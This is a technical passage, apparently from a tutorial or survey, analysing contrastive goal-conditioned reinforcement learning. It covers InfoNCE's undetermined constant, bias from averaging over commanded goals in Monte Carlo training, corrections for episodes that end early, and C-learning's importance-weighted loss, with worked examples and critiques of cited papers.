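Contrastive RL trains the policy to pick the action with the highest score for the commanded goal. Suppose a goal has a marginal of 0.1, and the agent can go left, with an occupancy of 0.2 on the goal, or right, with 0.3. The log ratios are log 2 ≈ 0.69 for left and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for right, so the agent should go right. Adding 1 to every score of the left anchor raises left's score to 1.69, so the policy would pick left, but the InfoNCE loss does not change. Eysenbach and colleagues warn more generally that the action that maximizes an optimal InfoNCE critic need not be the one that makes the goal most likely.

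Because c(s, a) does not depend on the goal, the resulting error favours the same actions for every goal. An agent could therefore drift left whatever its goal, even if its critic predicts the future perfectly well as measured by its training loss.

A constant reverses the choice between two actions when it favours the worse one by more than the difference in their log occupancies, and that difference is often small. Suppose an agent stays at its goal once it arrives, and one action delays its arrival by one step. Every visit to the goal then happens one step later, which multiplies the occupancy by γ. At γ = 0.99, the log occupancy falls by only about 0.01, so a constant that varies by 0.02 between actions could make the slower action score higher. Errors of that size would also hurt a critic trained with the binary loss, but that loss penalises them.

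The five-state example is unusual because no finite constant can make the wrong action at h score higher than the right one. The wrong action has a ratio of zero for the commanded goal, so its score is minus infinity.

Whether a leftover constant matters depends on what it varies with and how we use the scores. In the table, ranking actions means comparing actions in one state for one goal, and ranking goals means comparing several goals' ratios from one anchor.

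| The constant depends on | Ranking actions | Ranking goals | Recovering the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (global) | Safe | Safe | Needs one correction |
| s | Safe | Safe | Needs a correction for each state |
| g | Safe | Can go wrong | Needs a correction for each goal |
| (s, a) | Can go wrong | Safe | Needs a correction for each anchor |

The −log k shift of the binary loss belongs in the top row, and the −log p(g) term, by which the log ratio differs from the log occupancy, belongs in the row for g.

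The corrections in the last column work because the ratio averages 1 over states drawn from the marginal. The mean of exp f over those states is therefore exp c(s, a), and subtracting the logarithm of that mean from the scores removes the constant. Estimating the mean takes many sampled states for each anchor, and the estimate is poor if the anchor's futures are rare in the marginal. A method that needs only relative weights can instead cancel c(s, a) by dividing each exp f by the sum over the batch, as temporal-difference InfoNCE does.

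### The log-sum-exp penalty

Eysenbach and colleagues deal with the constant during training. They add a penalty to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.01:

E[ ( log Σ_j exp f(s, a, g_j) )² ]

where the B states g_j come from the marginal. Unlike the InfoNCE loss, this expression changes when we add a number to every score. To see where it drives the constant, put in an optimal InfoNCE critic. Then exp f is exp c(s, a) times the ratio, and

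log Σ_j exp f(s, a, g_j) = c(s, a) + log B + log r̄

where r̄ is the average ratio of the B sampled states. For a large batch r̄ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. The penalty is then about (c(s, a) + log B)², which is smallest at c(s, a) = −log B.

The paper concludes that the penalty drives the constant to 0 (1 in its notation) because its derivation replaces a sum over the batch with an expectation, which loses a factor of B. For a batch of 256, the constant actually goes to −5.55, almost the same as the −5.54 shift in the batch version of the binary loss. Neither shift affects which action is chosen.

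The same derivation makes a second approximation that affects how actions compare, because it treats the mean of a logarithm as the logarithm of the mean. The constant that minimizes the penalty is −log B − E[log r̄]. Suppose there are two samples, so B = 2. If an anchor's ratio is 1 for every state, r̄ is always 1 and E[log r̄] is 0, so the constant is −0.69. If the ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, r̄ is 0.5 a quarter of the time, 1.5 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Its mean is still 1, but E[log r̄] is ¼ log 0.5 + ¼ log 1.5, about −0.07, so the constant is −0.62. An action whose future-state distribution differs more from the marginal therefore gets a small bonus for every goal.

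For larger batches, the bonus is roughly the variance of the ratio divided by 2B. At B = 256, a variance of 10 gives a bonus of about 0.02, enough to offset about two wasted steps at γ = 0.99. But only the difference in bonus between actions in the same state matters, and actions that lead to similar futures have similar variances.

Code that reuses the training batch for the penalty includes the positive among the B states. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that one can ignore this extra term if the batch is large enough. The term changes the residue because positives tend to have high ratios. In the example with two samples, E[log r̄] becomes about +0.07 instead of −0.07, which lowers the uneven anchor's scores instead of raising them. For the term to be negligible, the batch must be large compared with the positive's ratio. If an anchor's futures have a ratio of 100,000, the positive dominates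 the sum of 256 terms and drives the constant to about −11.5. An action that leads somewhere rarely visited would then score about 6 points lower for every goal than it would if its constant matched that of an action with ordinary futures.

The small coefficient matters less because the InfoNCE loss does not change with the constant, so nothing opposes the penalty. In the tabular case, any positive coefficient leads to nearly the same constant. But the penalty's gradient becomes very small near the target. A constant that is off by 1 adds 0.01 to a loss that starts at 5.55, and one that is off by 0.01 adds a millionth. In practice, much of the consistency between actions probably comes from the network, which gives similar actions similar scores.

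The penalty also slightly changes the differences between scores, which the InfoNCE loss does determine. When the sampled states include one with a high ratio, the log-sum-exp is above its average, and the penalty pushes that state's score down. The combined optimum therefore slightly understates high ratios, by an amount proportional to the penalty's coefficient.

### Turning the softmax around

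The same batch of scores supports a different question. Instead of asking which future state belongs to an anchor, fix a future state g and ask which of B anchors it came from. The true anchor follows the distribution p(s, a | g), and the other anchors follow p(s, a). The earlier argument gives each anchor a probability proportional to p(s, a | g)/p(s, a), and by Bayes' rule

p(s, a | g) / p(s, a) = p^π(g | s, a) / p(g)

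The softmax now sums scores over different anchors for the same goal, so any term that depends only on the goal cancels. The optimal critic is therefore again the log occupancy ratio, but with an undetermined term c(g) added. According to the table, adding c(g) can't change which action scores highest.

The left and right actions have ratios of 2 and 3. If they are the two candidate anchors for the goal, the correct probabilities under the reversed softmax are 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected loss is 0.67. Adding 1 to the left action's scores raises its probability to 0.64 and the loss to 0.80, whereas the ordinary softmax loss stays the same.

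*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its critic this way, under the name "backward InfoNCE". It also keeps a log-sum-exp regularizer from the code it builds on. By the argument above, an exactly optimal critic would rank actions correctly without the regularizer.

Symmetric InfoNCE is the sum of the ordinary and reversed losses. The log occupancy ratio minimizes both losses, so a critic minimizes the sum only if it also minimizes both. Such a critic equals the log ratio plus some c(s, a) and also the log ratio plus some c(g), so c(s, a) = c(g) for every pair of anchor and goal. Both functions must therefore equal the same global constant, which remains undetermined.

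This last step requires the data to be connected, because the two functions have to agree only where the ratio is above zero. In the five-state example, x1 and x2 both lead to h, so the two halves of the data share one constant. Recordings from two separate mazes with no states in common would leave one constant for each maze. Having separate constants wouldn't affect the choice of action either, since only actions in a goal's own maze can reach it.

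JaxGCRL uses symmetric InfoNCE as its base loss. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduces this code library and benchmark for fast experiments with contrastive RL. Its eight simulated environments range from a two-jointed arm to a humanoid, and a run of 10 million steps takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

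The benchmark paper also compares this loss with variants of the contrastive loss FlatNCE, a Monte Carlo version of the forward-backward loss from *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, and three objectives (DPO, IPO and SPPO) from training language models on human preferences. The preference objectives raise the scores of positives and lower those of negatives. These losses differ in much more than the constant they leave undetermined, so a gap in success rates between two of them would not show that the constant caused it. A cleaner test would compare the ordinary, reversed and symmetric softmax, each with and without the penalty, and hold everything else fixed.

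In JaxGCRL the critic is the negative distance between the two vectors, −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖, rather than their inner product. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but its list of scoring functions includes it.) A negative distance is never above zero, while the log ratio is positive for every state that is more likely than usual, so this critic can only fit the log ratio plus a negative constant. With a global constant of −log B, it can represent ratios up to B, where the score reaches zero. The binary loss with one negative per positive allows no constant, so this critic could not reach that loss's optimum.

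At the optimum, the exponential of the critic is proportional to the occupancy for a given goal, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues write that the critic itself is proportional to it. The difference doesn't change which single action scores highest, but it matters when a calculation averages scores or adds another term to them.

### What a limited model can fit

So far the free constant has looked like a defect, but it also makes the loss easier to satisfy. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out the trade-off for language models, where the task is to predict a word y from its context x. Their model is

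p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the sum of exp(s(x, y)) over the whole vocabulary, is a normalizing constant of the kind that noise-contrastive estimation avoids computing. Ma and Collins compare a binary loss with a ranking loss, which is InfoNCE under another name. In our terms, the context is the anchor and the word is the future state, and the critic corresponds to s(x, y) minus the log probability of drawing y as a negative.

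Ma and Collins ask when each method is consistent, meaning that its estimate of p(y | x) converges to the truth as the data grow. The ranking loss is consistent if some setting of the model's parameters gives the right probabilities after division by Z(x), even if Z(x) varies with the context. The binary loss also requires either that Z(x) be the same for every context or that the score be flexible enough to absorb log Z(x). Both results hold for any number of negatives, even one, and as that number grows, both methods approach the statistical efficiency of maximum likelihood. The proofs assume finite sets of contexts and words and independent training examples. They also show that the ranking loss has a unique best parameter setting only if no other setting changes the scores by a function of x alone, which is the constant that InfoNCE leaves undetermined.

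Requiring a constant Z(x) is a strong condition because it imposes one equation for every context, and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. Mnih and Teh, who applied noise-contrastive estimation to language models in 2012, allowed a separate normalizing parameter for each context. Ma and Collins report that Mnih and Teh then set all these parameters to zero because this worked well in practice, without explaining why it did.

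A robot on a line shows what this means for a critic. It aims at a point μ and lands at g, which is μ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the algebra short, look only at the next landing place and draw the negatives from a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, not from the marginal. The log ratio is then

μg − μ²/2

Suppose the critic is a one-dimensional inner product. With φ = μ and ψ = g, its score is μg, which equals the log ratio plus μ²/2. Because μ²/2 depends only on the action, this critic minimizes the InfoNCE loss. The binary loss is minimized only by the log ratio itself, which a one-dimensional critic can't represent. It would need a second dimension for the term −μ²/2.

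The InfoNCE critic predicts the landing places perfectly once we normalize its scores, but using those scores to choose an action can give the wrong one. If the goal is at 1, aiming at 1 is better than aiming at 3, and the log ratios, 0.5 and −1.5, rank the two actions correctly. The critic's scores are 1 and 3, which reverse the ranking. For any positive goal, its score is highest when the robot aims as far to the right as possible. The harmful constant came from training, because the small model could fit the data only by leaving out the term that penalizes overshooting.

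This critic would not be optimal under the reversed softmax, because μ²/2 depends on the action, not the goal. Losses that preserve the ranking of actions therefore need a model that can represent the normalization of each action's scores. Ma and Collins show that the ordinary softmax works with a weaker model, which is enough for predicting words. A control task loses part of that advantage because it compares scores across anchors.

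### The constant in recent systems

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train an agent to watch a single demonstration, infer its goal and then pursue that goal. They use symmetric InfoNCE, which leaves only a global constant, and they write the optimal critic with no constant at all. For most uses this would be a harmless simplification. But their policy does not simply maximize the critic. It maximizes the average of

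exp f(s, a, g) − α log π(a | s, g)

where the second term rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied and α sets the strength of that reward. A global constant c multiplies the first term by exp(c) and leaves the second alone, so it has the same effect as changing α.

The paper sets α to 0.00001. If the constant were −log B with a batch size of 256, the policy would behave as if the constant were zero and α were 256 times larger, about 0.0026. Batch sizes in the experiments range from 256 to 1,024, so the effective α could differ by a factor of four at the same nominal α. Whether this happens depends on the constant's value after training, which symmetric InfoNCE alone does not determine.

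The problem takes a different form in a larger system. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) pretrain a robot-control model with contrastive RL, using written instructions as goals. They start from an existing model that handles images and text, and training adds a vector φ for the current situation and action and a vector ψ for the instruction. Their expression for the optimal InfoNCE critic includes a term c(s, a), which they say the network absorbs into a learned bias, leaving the relative timing information intact.

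That explanation is not sufficient, because a term that varies with the situation and action can alter any comparison between two moments in a task, whether or not the network stores it as a bias. PRTS prevents this with its second loss, a reversed softmax that fixes an instruction and spreads probability over the situations in the batch. Within the matching task, a situation with T − t steps left gets a target proportional to γ^(T−t). Zhang and colleagues prove that for expert demonstrations that always reach the goal at step T, the optimal score is the log occupancy plus a constant C(l) that depends only on the instruction l, so scores for one instruction are comparable over time.

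The total loss adds the two directions, but it differs slightly from the symmetric case above because the ordinary softmax in PRTS only has to match each situation to its own instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that this softmax depends little on how much of the task remains. If every situation in the data belongs to only one task, the data split into separate parts, like the two mazes, and each instruction can have its own constant. We can then use the ordinary softmax to compare instructions for a given situation and the reversed softmax to compare situations for a given instruction.

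The paper plots both comparisons for one recorded demonstration of a robot putting two shoes in a box, a task the model had not trained on. Under the correct instruction, the score climbs unevenly from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 as the box closes. Under an instruction that names objects absent from the scene, it stays between 0.04 and 0.20. This is the expected pattern, but it comes from a single recording.

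The plotted score rises less than a log occupancy should. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, moving 383 steps closer to the goal should raise the log occupancy by about 1.9, but the score rises by 0.29 over roughly that stretch. A global constant or a constant for each instruction would cancel in this difference, so neither can explain the gap. Scaling might explain it, because PRTS normalizes its vectors to length 1 and multiplies their inner product by a learned factor during training. If the plot shows the inner product before that multiplication, its shape is informative but its values are not in units of log probability.

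Any remaining c(s, a) would have only an indirect effect on the robot's behaviour, because PRTS doesn't choose actions by maximizing the critic. A separate module, trained afterwards on demonstrations, generates the movements from the model's internal representations. Zhang and colleagues also pretrained an otherwise identical model without the contrastive losses. Adding the losses raised average success from 97.8 to 98.4 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On two altered versions that neither model had trained on, average success rose from 76.5 to 81.4 per cent (LIBERO-Plus) and from 53.8 to 58.8 per cent (LIBERO-Pro), although the losses lowered success by 2.2 points when LIBERO-Pro changed the appearance or size of the objects. These results support contrastive pretraining as a way to learn useful representations, but they could also have occurred with a critic far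 from the log occupancy ratio, since the robot never acts on the critic's scores.

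## Whose future does Monte Carlo contrastive reinforcement learning estimate?

With either loss, the best critic reflects the behaviour that produced the positives. In contrastive RL, the positives come from runs in which the agent was pursuing many goals, so the critic reflects a blend of behaviours. But to choose an action, the agent needs to predict what will happen if it pursues one particular goal from now on.

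### The algorithm

Monte Carlo contrastive RL, as Eysenbach and colleagues describe it, alternates between acting and training. To act, the agent receives a commanded goal, follows its policy π(a | s, g) until the run ends, and stores the run in a replay buffer. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of anchors (s, a) from the buffer.
2. Draw a positive for each anchor from later in the same run, at a geometric delay, and use the other anchors' positives as its negatives.
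3. Update the critic to reduce the contrastive loss.
4. Draw states and goals from the buffer independently of each other, sample an action from the policy for each pair, and update the policy to raise the critic's score f(s, a, g).

In the paper's experiments, the buffer holds a million transitions and starts with 10,000 from random actions. On tasks where the agent observes the state directly, it collects 16 transitions, trains for 16 steps, and repeats.

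The goals in step 4 are random states, which need not lie in the future of the states they are paired with. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried drawing goals from each state's own future, but this consistently gave poor results, perhaps because the policy then practised only on easy goals. With random goals, the policy relies on the critic for many pairs of state and goal that never occur in the same run.

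The critic trains on an anchor and a state that the agent later reached, without using the commanded goal that the agent was pursuing at the time.

### An average over commands

Write g′ for the commanded goal of a run. A positive for the anchor (s, a) comes from a run with some command g′, and the rest of that run follows the policy for g′. The distribution of positives is therefore

p^avg(g | s, a) = Σ_{g′} p(g′ | s, a) p^{π(·|·, g′)}(g | s, a)

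where p(g′ | s, a) is the share of the anchor's occurrences that come from runs commanded to reach g′. By the earlier derivation, the best critic for the binary loss is the logarithm of p^avg(g | s, a)/p(g).

The Q-function in Lemma 4.1 of the contrastive RL paper therefore describes the averaged behaviour, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that it is not the Q-function of the policy commanded to reach g. They explain in a footnote that C-learning estimates how likely the policy for g is to visit g, while contrastive RL estimates how likely a visit to g is when averaged over the policies for all commands.

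The difference between the two Q-functions depends on how strongly the policy responds to its command. An untrained policy that ignores the command behaves the same way for every goal, so the two Q-functions are equal. Training is meant to teach the policy to pursue different goals in different ways, and the Q-functions diverge as it learns to do so.

### Is the average a single policy?

The contrastive RL paper also states that the averaged distribution is the occupancy of one policy,

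π̄(a | s) = Σ_{g′} π(a | s, g′) p(g′ | s)

which mixes the actions for different commands according to how often each command is in force in state s. This policy is Markov, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, make the same claim about a related family of methods. Both papers cite Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis for it.

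The five-state example shows that the claim is wrong in general. Every recorded run from x1 went to g1, and every run from x2 went to g2. The marginal of g2 is 5/12.

| Behaviour after x1 | Occupancy of g2 | Occupancy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged Markov policy | 1/4 | 0.6 |
| Policy commanded to reach g2 | 1/2 | 1.2 |

The averaged policy chooses a1 and a2 with equal probability at h, because the runs commanded to reach each goal account for half of the visits to h. Starting from x1, the averaged policy therefore goes to g2 half the time, although no recorded run from x1 goes there.

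The recorded runs differ from the averaged policy because the command links earlier and later actions. Half of all visits to h continue with a1, but every visit that came from x1 does, because the command at x1 is still in force at h. A Markov policy can't reproduce this pattern because its action at h can't depend on where the run began.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, proved this point with an almost identical five-state environment. They also explain which part of the claim is true. The classic theorem is about overall occupancy, averaged over the starting states. If half the runs start at x1 and half at x2, the recorded runs and the averaged policy both spend half their discounted future in h and a quarter in each goal. The agreement can fail once we ask about the future from one particular state. (The last line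 of their calculation prints (1 − γ)²/4 where the preceding line gives γ²(1 − γ)/4, but both are positive, which is all the proof needs.)

Ghugare and colleagues describe the difference as one of timing, since a recorded run keeps one command throughout, while the averaged policy in effect draws a new one at every step. The two agree if the agent pursues only one goal, if its policy ignores the command, or if runs with different commands never pass through the same states. Otherwise they can differ, even with unlimited data. In the example, the ratio for (x1, g2) would still be 0 however many runs of the same kind were recorded.

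One remedy is to change the positives, as Ghugare and colleagues do for methods that learn by imitating the actions in recorded runs. Half the time, they replace the goal in a training example with a later state from another run that passes close to the original goal. In the five-state example, this could pair a run from x1 that reaches h with g2, taken from a run that started at x2. Replacing goals this way improved performance on unseen combinations by up to a factor of 2.5, but it requires a measure of which states are close. In a contrastive method, it would also change what the critic estimates, because the replacement state lies two geometric delays away instead of one.

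A neural network might still give (x1, g2) a reasonable score by generalizing from similar anchors. In the experiments in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), contrastive RL did much worse on tasks that required stitching than on its training tasks, even in the simplest setting, which suggests that this generalization is unreliable. A method that bootstraps from its own predictions can obtain the value 1.2 from the same data by choosing the action at h that suits g2.

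### When the average favours the wrong action

The missing route from x1 did not affect the choice of action there, because x1 has only one action. The choice can go wrong when there are more. Suppose a new starting state has two actions, a shortcut that leads directly to h and a detour that takes one step longer. At h, action a1 still leads to g1 and a2 to g2.

Suppose the two goals are commanded equally often and every run chooses correctly at h. Runs to g2 always take the shortcut, but runs to g1 take it only a quarter of the time, because the policy for g1 is not yet very good. With γ = 0.5, the occupancies of g1 are as follows.

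| Behaviour after the first action | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Averaged Markov policy | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Policy commanded to reach g1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The shortcut is twice as good as the detour under either Markov policy, but looks less than half as good as the detour in the recorded runs. Four-fifths of the runs that took the shortcut were heading for g2 and never visited g1, while every run that took the detour was heading for g1. The detour scores well because taking it indicates that the agent was commanded to reach g1, even though it slows the agent down.

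An optimal Monte Carlo critic therefore ranks the detour first for g1. Training the policy on this critic makes it take the detour every time, which lowers its occupancy of g1 from 0.3125 to 0.25. Collecting new data then makes the error worse, because no run that takes the shortcut is heading for g1 any more. Starting from a better policy doesn't solve the problem. If runs to g1 took the shortcut 90 per cent of the time, the shortcut's recorded occupancy of g1 would be about 0.24, below the detour's 0.25.

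This example is extreme because the first action reveals so much about the command. If the agent explores widely, or if many commands lead to similar behaviour, the action reveals less and the bias is smaller.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues found evidence that the balance of the data matters when they studied methods that relabel each run with a state it reached and then imitate its actions. Such a method averages the policies for different commands before improving the result, and the averaging can leave the policy worse than it was. Their proposed correction, which removes the averaging, gave a median improvement of only 3 per cent on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, but 149 per cent on versions with skewed actions and 62 per cent on versions with skewed goals. These figures are for imitation, not contrastive critics, but they suggest that benchmarks with evenly spread data can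 hide the harm from averaging over commands.

### The improvement guarantee

Eysenbach and colleagues prove a guarantee for contrastive RL by adding a filter, which they take from the imitation paper. Suppose a training example joins an anchor to a state s_j that the agent reached later in the run. The filter compares how likely the recorded segment τ between them was under the actual command g′ with how likely it would have been if the command had been s_j. It keeps the example only if

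| π(τ | g′) / π(τ | s_j) − 1 | ≤ ε

The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this fraction, which leaves a product of ratios of action probabilities. A small tolerance ε keeps only segments that the policy for s_j would have produced about as often as the policy that collected them. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues describe the choice of ε as a trade-off, since a larger value keeps more data but adds bias.

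Lemma 4.2 assumes finite sets of states and actions, with a separate value for each, and an optimal critic. Under these assumptions, it states that one round of filtered contrastive RL gives a new policy whose expected return, for every goal that can be commanded, is at least the old policy's return minus

2γε / (1 − γ)

The return here is an occupancy, so it can't exceed 1 in a discrete environment. At γ = 0.99 the lemma bounds the loss by 198ε, so it is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. For a segment of 100 steps, the two policies' action probabilities must then agree to within about one part in 20,000 at each step, unless the differences cancel.

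The detour example suggests that the lemma also needs a stronger assumption. When ε is 0, the lemma permits no loss. Every run in the example reached its commanded goal, so the fraction for each of those goals is 1 and the filter keeps the examples. The filter may remove some examples whose later state is h or the extra state on the detour, depending on how the policy would act if commanded to go there. In every case, the critic still ranks the detour first and the return for g1 still falls by 0.0625.

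The filter fails here because it can only check paths in the data. Runs to g2 never continue from h to g1, so they give the filter nothing to reject, but they still count among the runs that took the shortcut. The printed proof relies on the Q-functions for two different commands being within ε of each other, which would follow if the tolerance applied to every possible path. But the policy would then have to behave almost the same way whatever its command, so the guarantee would cover very few useful agents.

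Eysenbach and colleagues report that filtering can hurt performance in practice, and they left the filter out of their main experiments. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the algorithm they used there, and the evidence for that algorithm is empirical.

### Older data in the replay buffer

The average is over earlier versions of the policy as well as commands, because the replay buffer also contains runs from those versions. The positives for an anchor are therefore a mixture of what happened under each version that took that action in that state. Eysenbach and colleagues describe contrastive RL as an on-policy algorithm because it estimates the Q-function only for the policy that collected the data. But they reuse data about as heavily as off-policy methods do, training on each transition 256 times before it leaves the buffer.

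This reuse can penalize actions the agent tried early. Suppose action A gives an occupancy of 0.1 on the goal if an early version of the policy acts afterwards, and 0.4 if the current version does. If half the recorded uses of A come from each version, the critic's target is 0.25. If only the current version has tried action B, with an occupancy of 0.3, the critic ranks B above A, although A is now the better choice.

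A smaller buffer would reduce this bias by discarding old runs sooner, but it would also leave fewer runs for each region of the environment. Shrinking the buffer would not remove the average over commands, which would remain even if a single version of the policy collected all the data.

### Episodes that end early

Because recorded runs end, samplers often rescale the probabilities of the delays that fit within a run so that they add up to 1. This favours nearby states. When runs end in failure, for example because a robot fell over, it also discards information about which actions are safe.

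Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, worked out what is lost. Let μ(g | s, a) be the occupancy of g when only states before a failure count. Its total over all states is the survival mass Z(s, a), the probability that a geometric delay ends before the agent fails. For a run with L valid states left after the anchor, the survival mass is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^(L−1)) = 1 − γ^L

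At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.10 for a run that fails after 10 more states and 0.63 for one that lasts another 100.

The value that should guide the policy is μ, but a contrastive critic learns from positives whose probabilities add up to 1. If the rescaling divides μ by Z, the best critic is

f*(s, a, g) = log[ μ(g | s, a) / p(g) ] − log Z(s, a)

The lost mass is now a term that depends on the state and action. Suppose two actions both take a robot to its goal on the next step. After the first action, the robot falls once it has spent 10 steps there, and after the second, it stays up indefinitely. All the recorded futures are at the goal in both cases, so the two actions get the same score, even though their true occupancies are about 0.10 and 1.

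This term has the same form as the free constant in InfoNCE but a different cause. The binary loss doesn't remove it, because the positives are already rescaled and the loss fits them correctly. The log-sum-exp penalty doesn't remove it either, because it pushes the critic towards a ratio that averages 1 over the marginal, and the rescaled ratio already does.

In practice, samplers rescale each run separately, which also distorts the relative frequency of different futures. Suppose γ = 0.5 and, from some anchor, half the runs visit state u once and then fail, while the other half go to state v and stay there. The correct occupancies are 0.25 for u and 0.5 for v, so v should be twice as common among the positives. Rescaling gives every run equal weight, so u and v become equally common.

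Li and colleagues correct the two errors separately. They multiply each anchor's InfoNCE loss by the survival mass of its run (0.5 for runs through u and 1 for runs through v), which restores the relative frequencies to one to two. To put back the missing mass, they train a small extra network to predict Z(s, a). For each training label, they draw a geometric delay and record whether the agent failed before it ended. The policy then maximizes f(s, a, g) + log Z(s, a).

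They compared this method with uncorrected contrastive RL on 12 simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The corrected agents survived longer and spent more time at the goal on all 12. On a task in which a humanoid walks to a target, time at the goal rose from 22 steps without the correction to 266 with it. The share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal at least once rose on seven tasks but fell on the other five.

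An ablation on four of the tasks tested the two corrections separately. On the humanoid task, with smaller networks, the agent spent 14 steps at the goal with neither correction, 28 with the weighted loss alone, 289 with the log Z term alone and 297 with both. Nearly all of the gain came from restoring the log Z term, which depends on the state and action. This is good evidence that such terms can matter a great deal in practice. Li and colleagues had made falls more likely by reducing ground friction and weakening the humanoid's joints, so the effect would probably be smaller in tasks where agents rarely fail.

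Runs that end at the time limit need different treatment, since the agent might have carried on successfully. When Li and colleagues train the survival network, they count a delay that extends past the limit as survival, and they acknowledge that this can overestimate Z. They leave the positives rescaled in these cases. Treating failure as an absorbing state would instead make the occupancy add up to 1 without rescaling. They decided against this because so many anchors would share the failure state that negative sampling would need special handling, and because no one would command failure as a goal.

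### Anchors with several actions

Putting more of the agent's behaviour into the anchor also changes whose future the critic estimates. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single action with a sequence of H actions, usually three. The positive is still a state at a geometric delay from s, so it may come before or after the end of the sequence. The critic estimates where the agent ends up, given that it takes these H actions and then continues as the recorded runs did.

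Averaging over commands affects the estimate less when the anchor includes a longer action sequence. In the detour example, an anchor with two actions can specify the shortcut followed by a1. Every recorded run that took these actions was heading for g1, and the sequence's occupancy of g1 is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the detour. The critic then correctly ranks the shortcut first. A longer sequence doesn't help with the missing route from x1 to g2 in the original example, because no recorded run from x1 continues with a2.

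Korniak and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to the extra information in a sequence of actions. Using noisy recordings of a robot moving a cube, they measured how often a critic picked out an anchor's true future from a batch of candidates. Adding one action to the state raised this accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 actions raised it by about 9.5. With sequences of three actions, average success rose in relative terms by 31.7 per cent across 18 offline manipulation datasets and by 93.1 per cent across 11 online environments. The benefit was largest with noisy data. On a family of puzzle tasks, average success rose from 9 to 34 per cent with noisy recordings but went from 29 to 28 per cent with clean ones. This pattern fits the idea that a single noisy action reveals little about where a run is heading, but Korniak and colleagues found that the extra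 information alone did not explain why the advantage grew with the noise.

More accurate critics did not always give better policies. On the cube task, success peaked at about 72 per cent with sequences of five actions and fell almost to zero with sequences of 30, even though the critic was most accurate at 30. Korniak and colleagues then trained a critic for short sequences to reproduce the long-sequence critic's values. A policy based on this new critic succeeded about half the time, which suggests that the long-sequence critic contained useful information but its own policy could not find good sequences of 30 actions.

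Longer anchors can also introduce their own bias when the environment is random. Suppose a door is open half the time, and the agent walks up to it and goes forward only if it is open. In the recorded runs, the sequence "approach, go forward" always gets the agent through, because the agent never went forward when the door was closed. The critic's estimate is correct for these runs, in which the agent could see the door before choosing its second action. But an agent that commits to both actions in advance will get through only half the time, so for that agent the estimate is twice as high as it should be.

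## How does C-learning reach the ratio from single transitions?

Monte Carlo training takes future states from whole recorded runs, so its critic can only describe the behaviour that produced those runs. C-learning works from single transitions, each with a state, an action and the next state. The policy we want to evaluate supplies the next action, so the critic can predict which states that policy would reach, even if that policy has never acted in the environment. In the contrastive RL paper, Eysenbach and colleagues class C-learning as a special case of contrastive RL because its critic also learns to tell future states from random ones.

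### Replacing futures that nobody recorded

The method starts from the recursion for occupancy given earlier:

p^π(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ p^π(g | s′, a′) ]

With probability 1 − γ, then, a positive is the next state s′, and otherwise it comes from the future of (s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's next action. Write C(s, a, g) for σ(f(s, a, g)), the classifier's probability of "positive". The positive half of the binary loss then splits in two:

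E₊[ log C(s, a, g) ] = (1 − γ) E[ log C(s, a, s′) ] + γ E[ log C(s, a, g⁺) ]

where g⁺ follows the occupancy of (s′, a′). We can estimate the first part from transitions. The second needs future states that the policy would visit after a′, and the data may not contain any.

Importance sampling gets around this. It estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. For any function v(g),

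Σ_g p^π(g | s′, a′) v(g) = Σ_g p(g) · [ p^π(g | s′, a′) / p(g) ] · v(g)

The left side averages over the missing futures. The right side averages over random states from the marginal, each weighted by the occupancy ratio at the next step. The odds of the optimal binary classifier equal that ratio, so the critic can supply its own weights:

w = C(s′, a′, g) / (1 − C(s′, a′, g)) = exp f(s′, a′, g)

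With g drawn from the marginal, the C-learning loss is

L(f) = −E[ (1 − γ) log C(s, a, s′) + γ w log C(s, a, g) + log(1 − C(s, a, g)) ]

The first term labels the next state as a positive. The second term labels a random state g as a positive, with a weight γw that grows with the odds that g is a future state of (s′, a′). The third term labels the same g as a negative, with weight 1. Together, the two labels for g are equivalent to a single soft label of γw/(1 + γw) with weight 1 + γw.

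In the five-state example, take the anchor x1 and a policy that chooses a2 at h. Twelve typical draws from the marginal contain h twice and each goal five times. The correct weight for g2 is 2.4, so its five draws have a total positive weight of 5 × 0.5 × 2.4 = 6 and a total negative weight of 5. The best odds are therefore 6/5 = 1.2, although no recorded run went from x1 to g2.

Training passes no gradient through the weight w. The weight stands in for the occupancy of (s′, a′), which depends on the environment and the policy but not on the critic. Since −γw log C is never negative, a gradient through w would lower the loss by shrinking the odds at the next step, whether or not g is a likely future.

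The algorithms printed in the C-learning paper contain two mistakes that an implementation has to correct. They sample the next action from the policy at the current state, but the recursion uses the policy at the next state. They also subtract the gradient of an objective that training should maximize.

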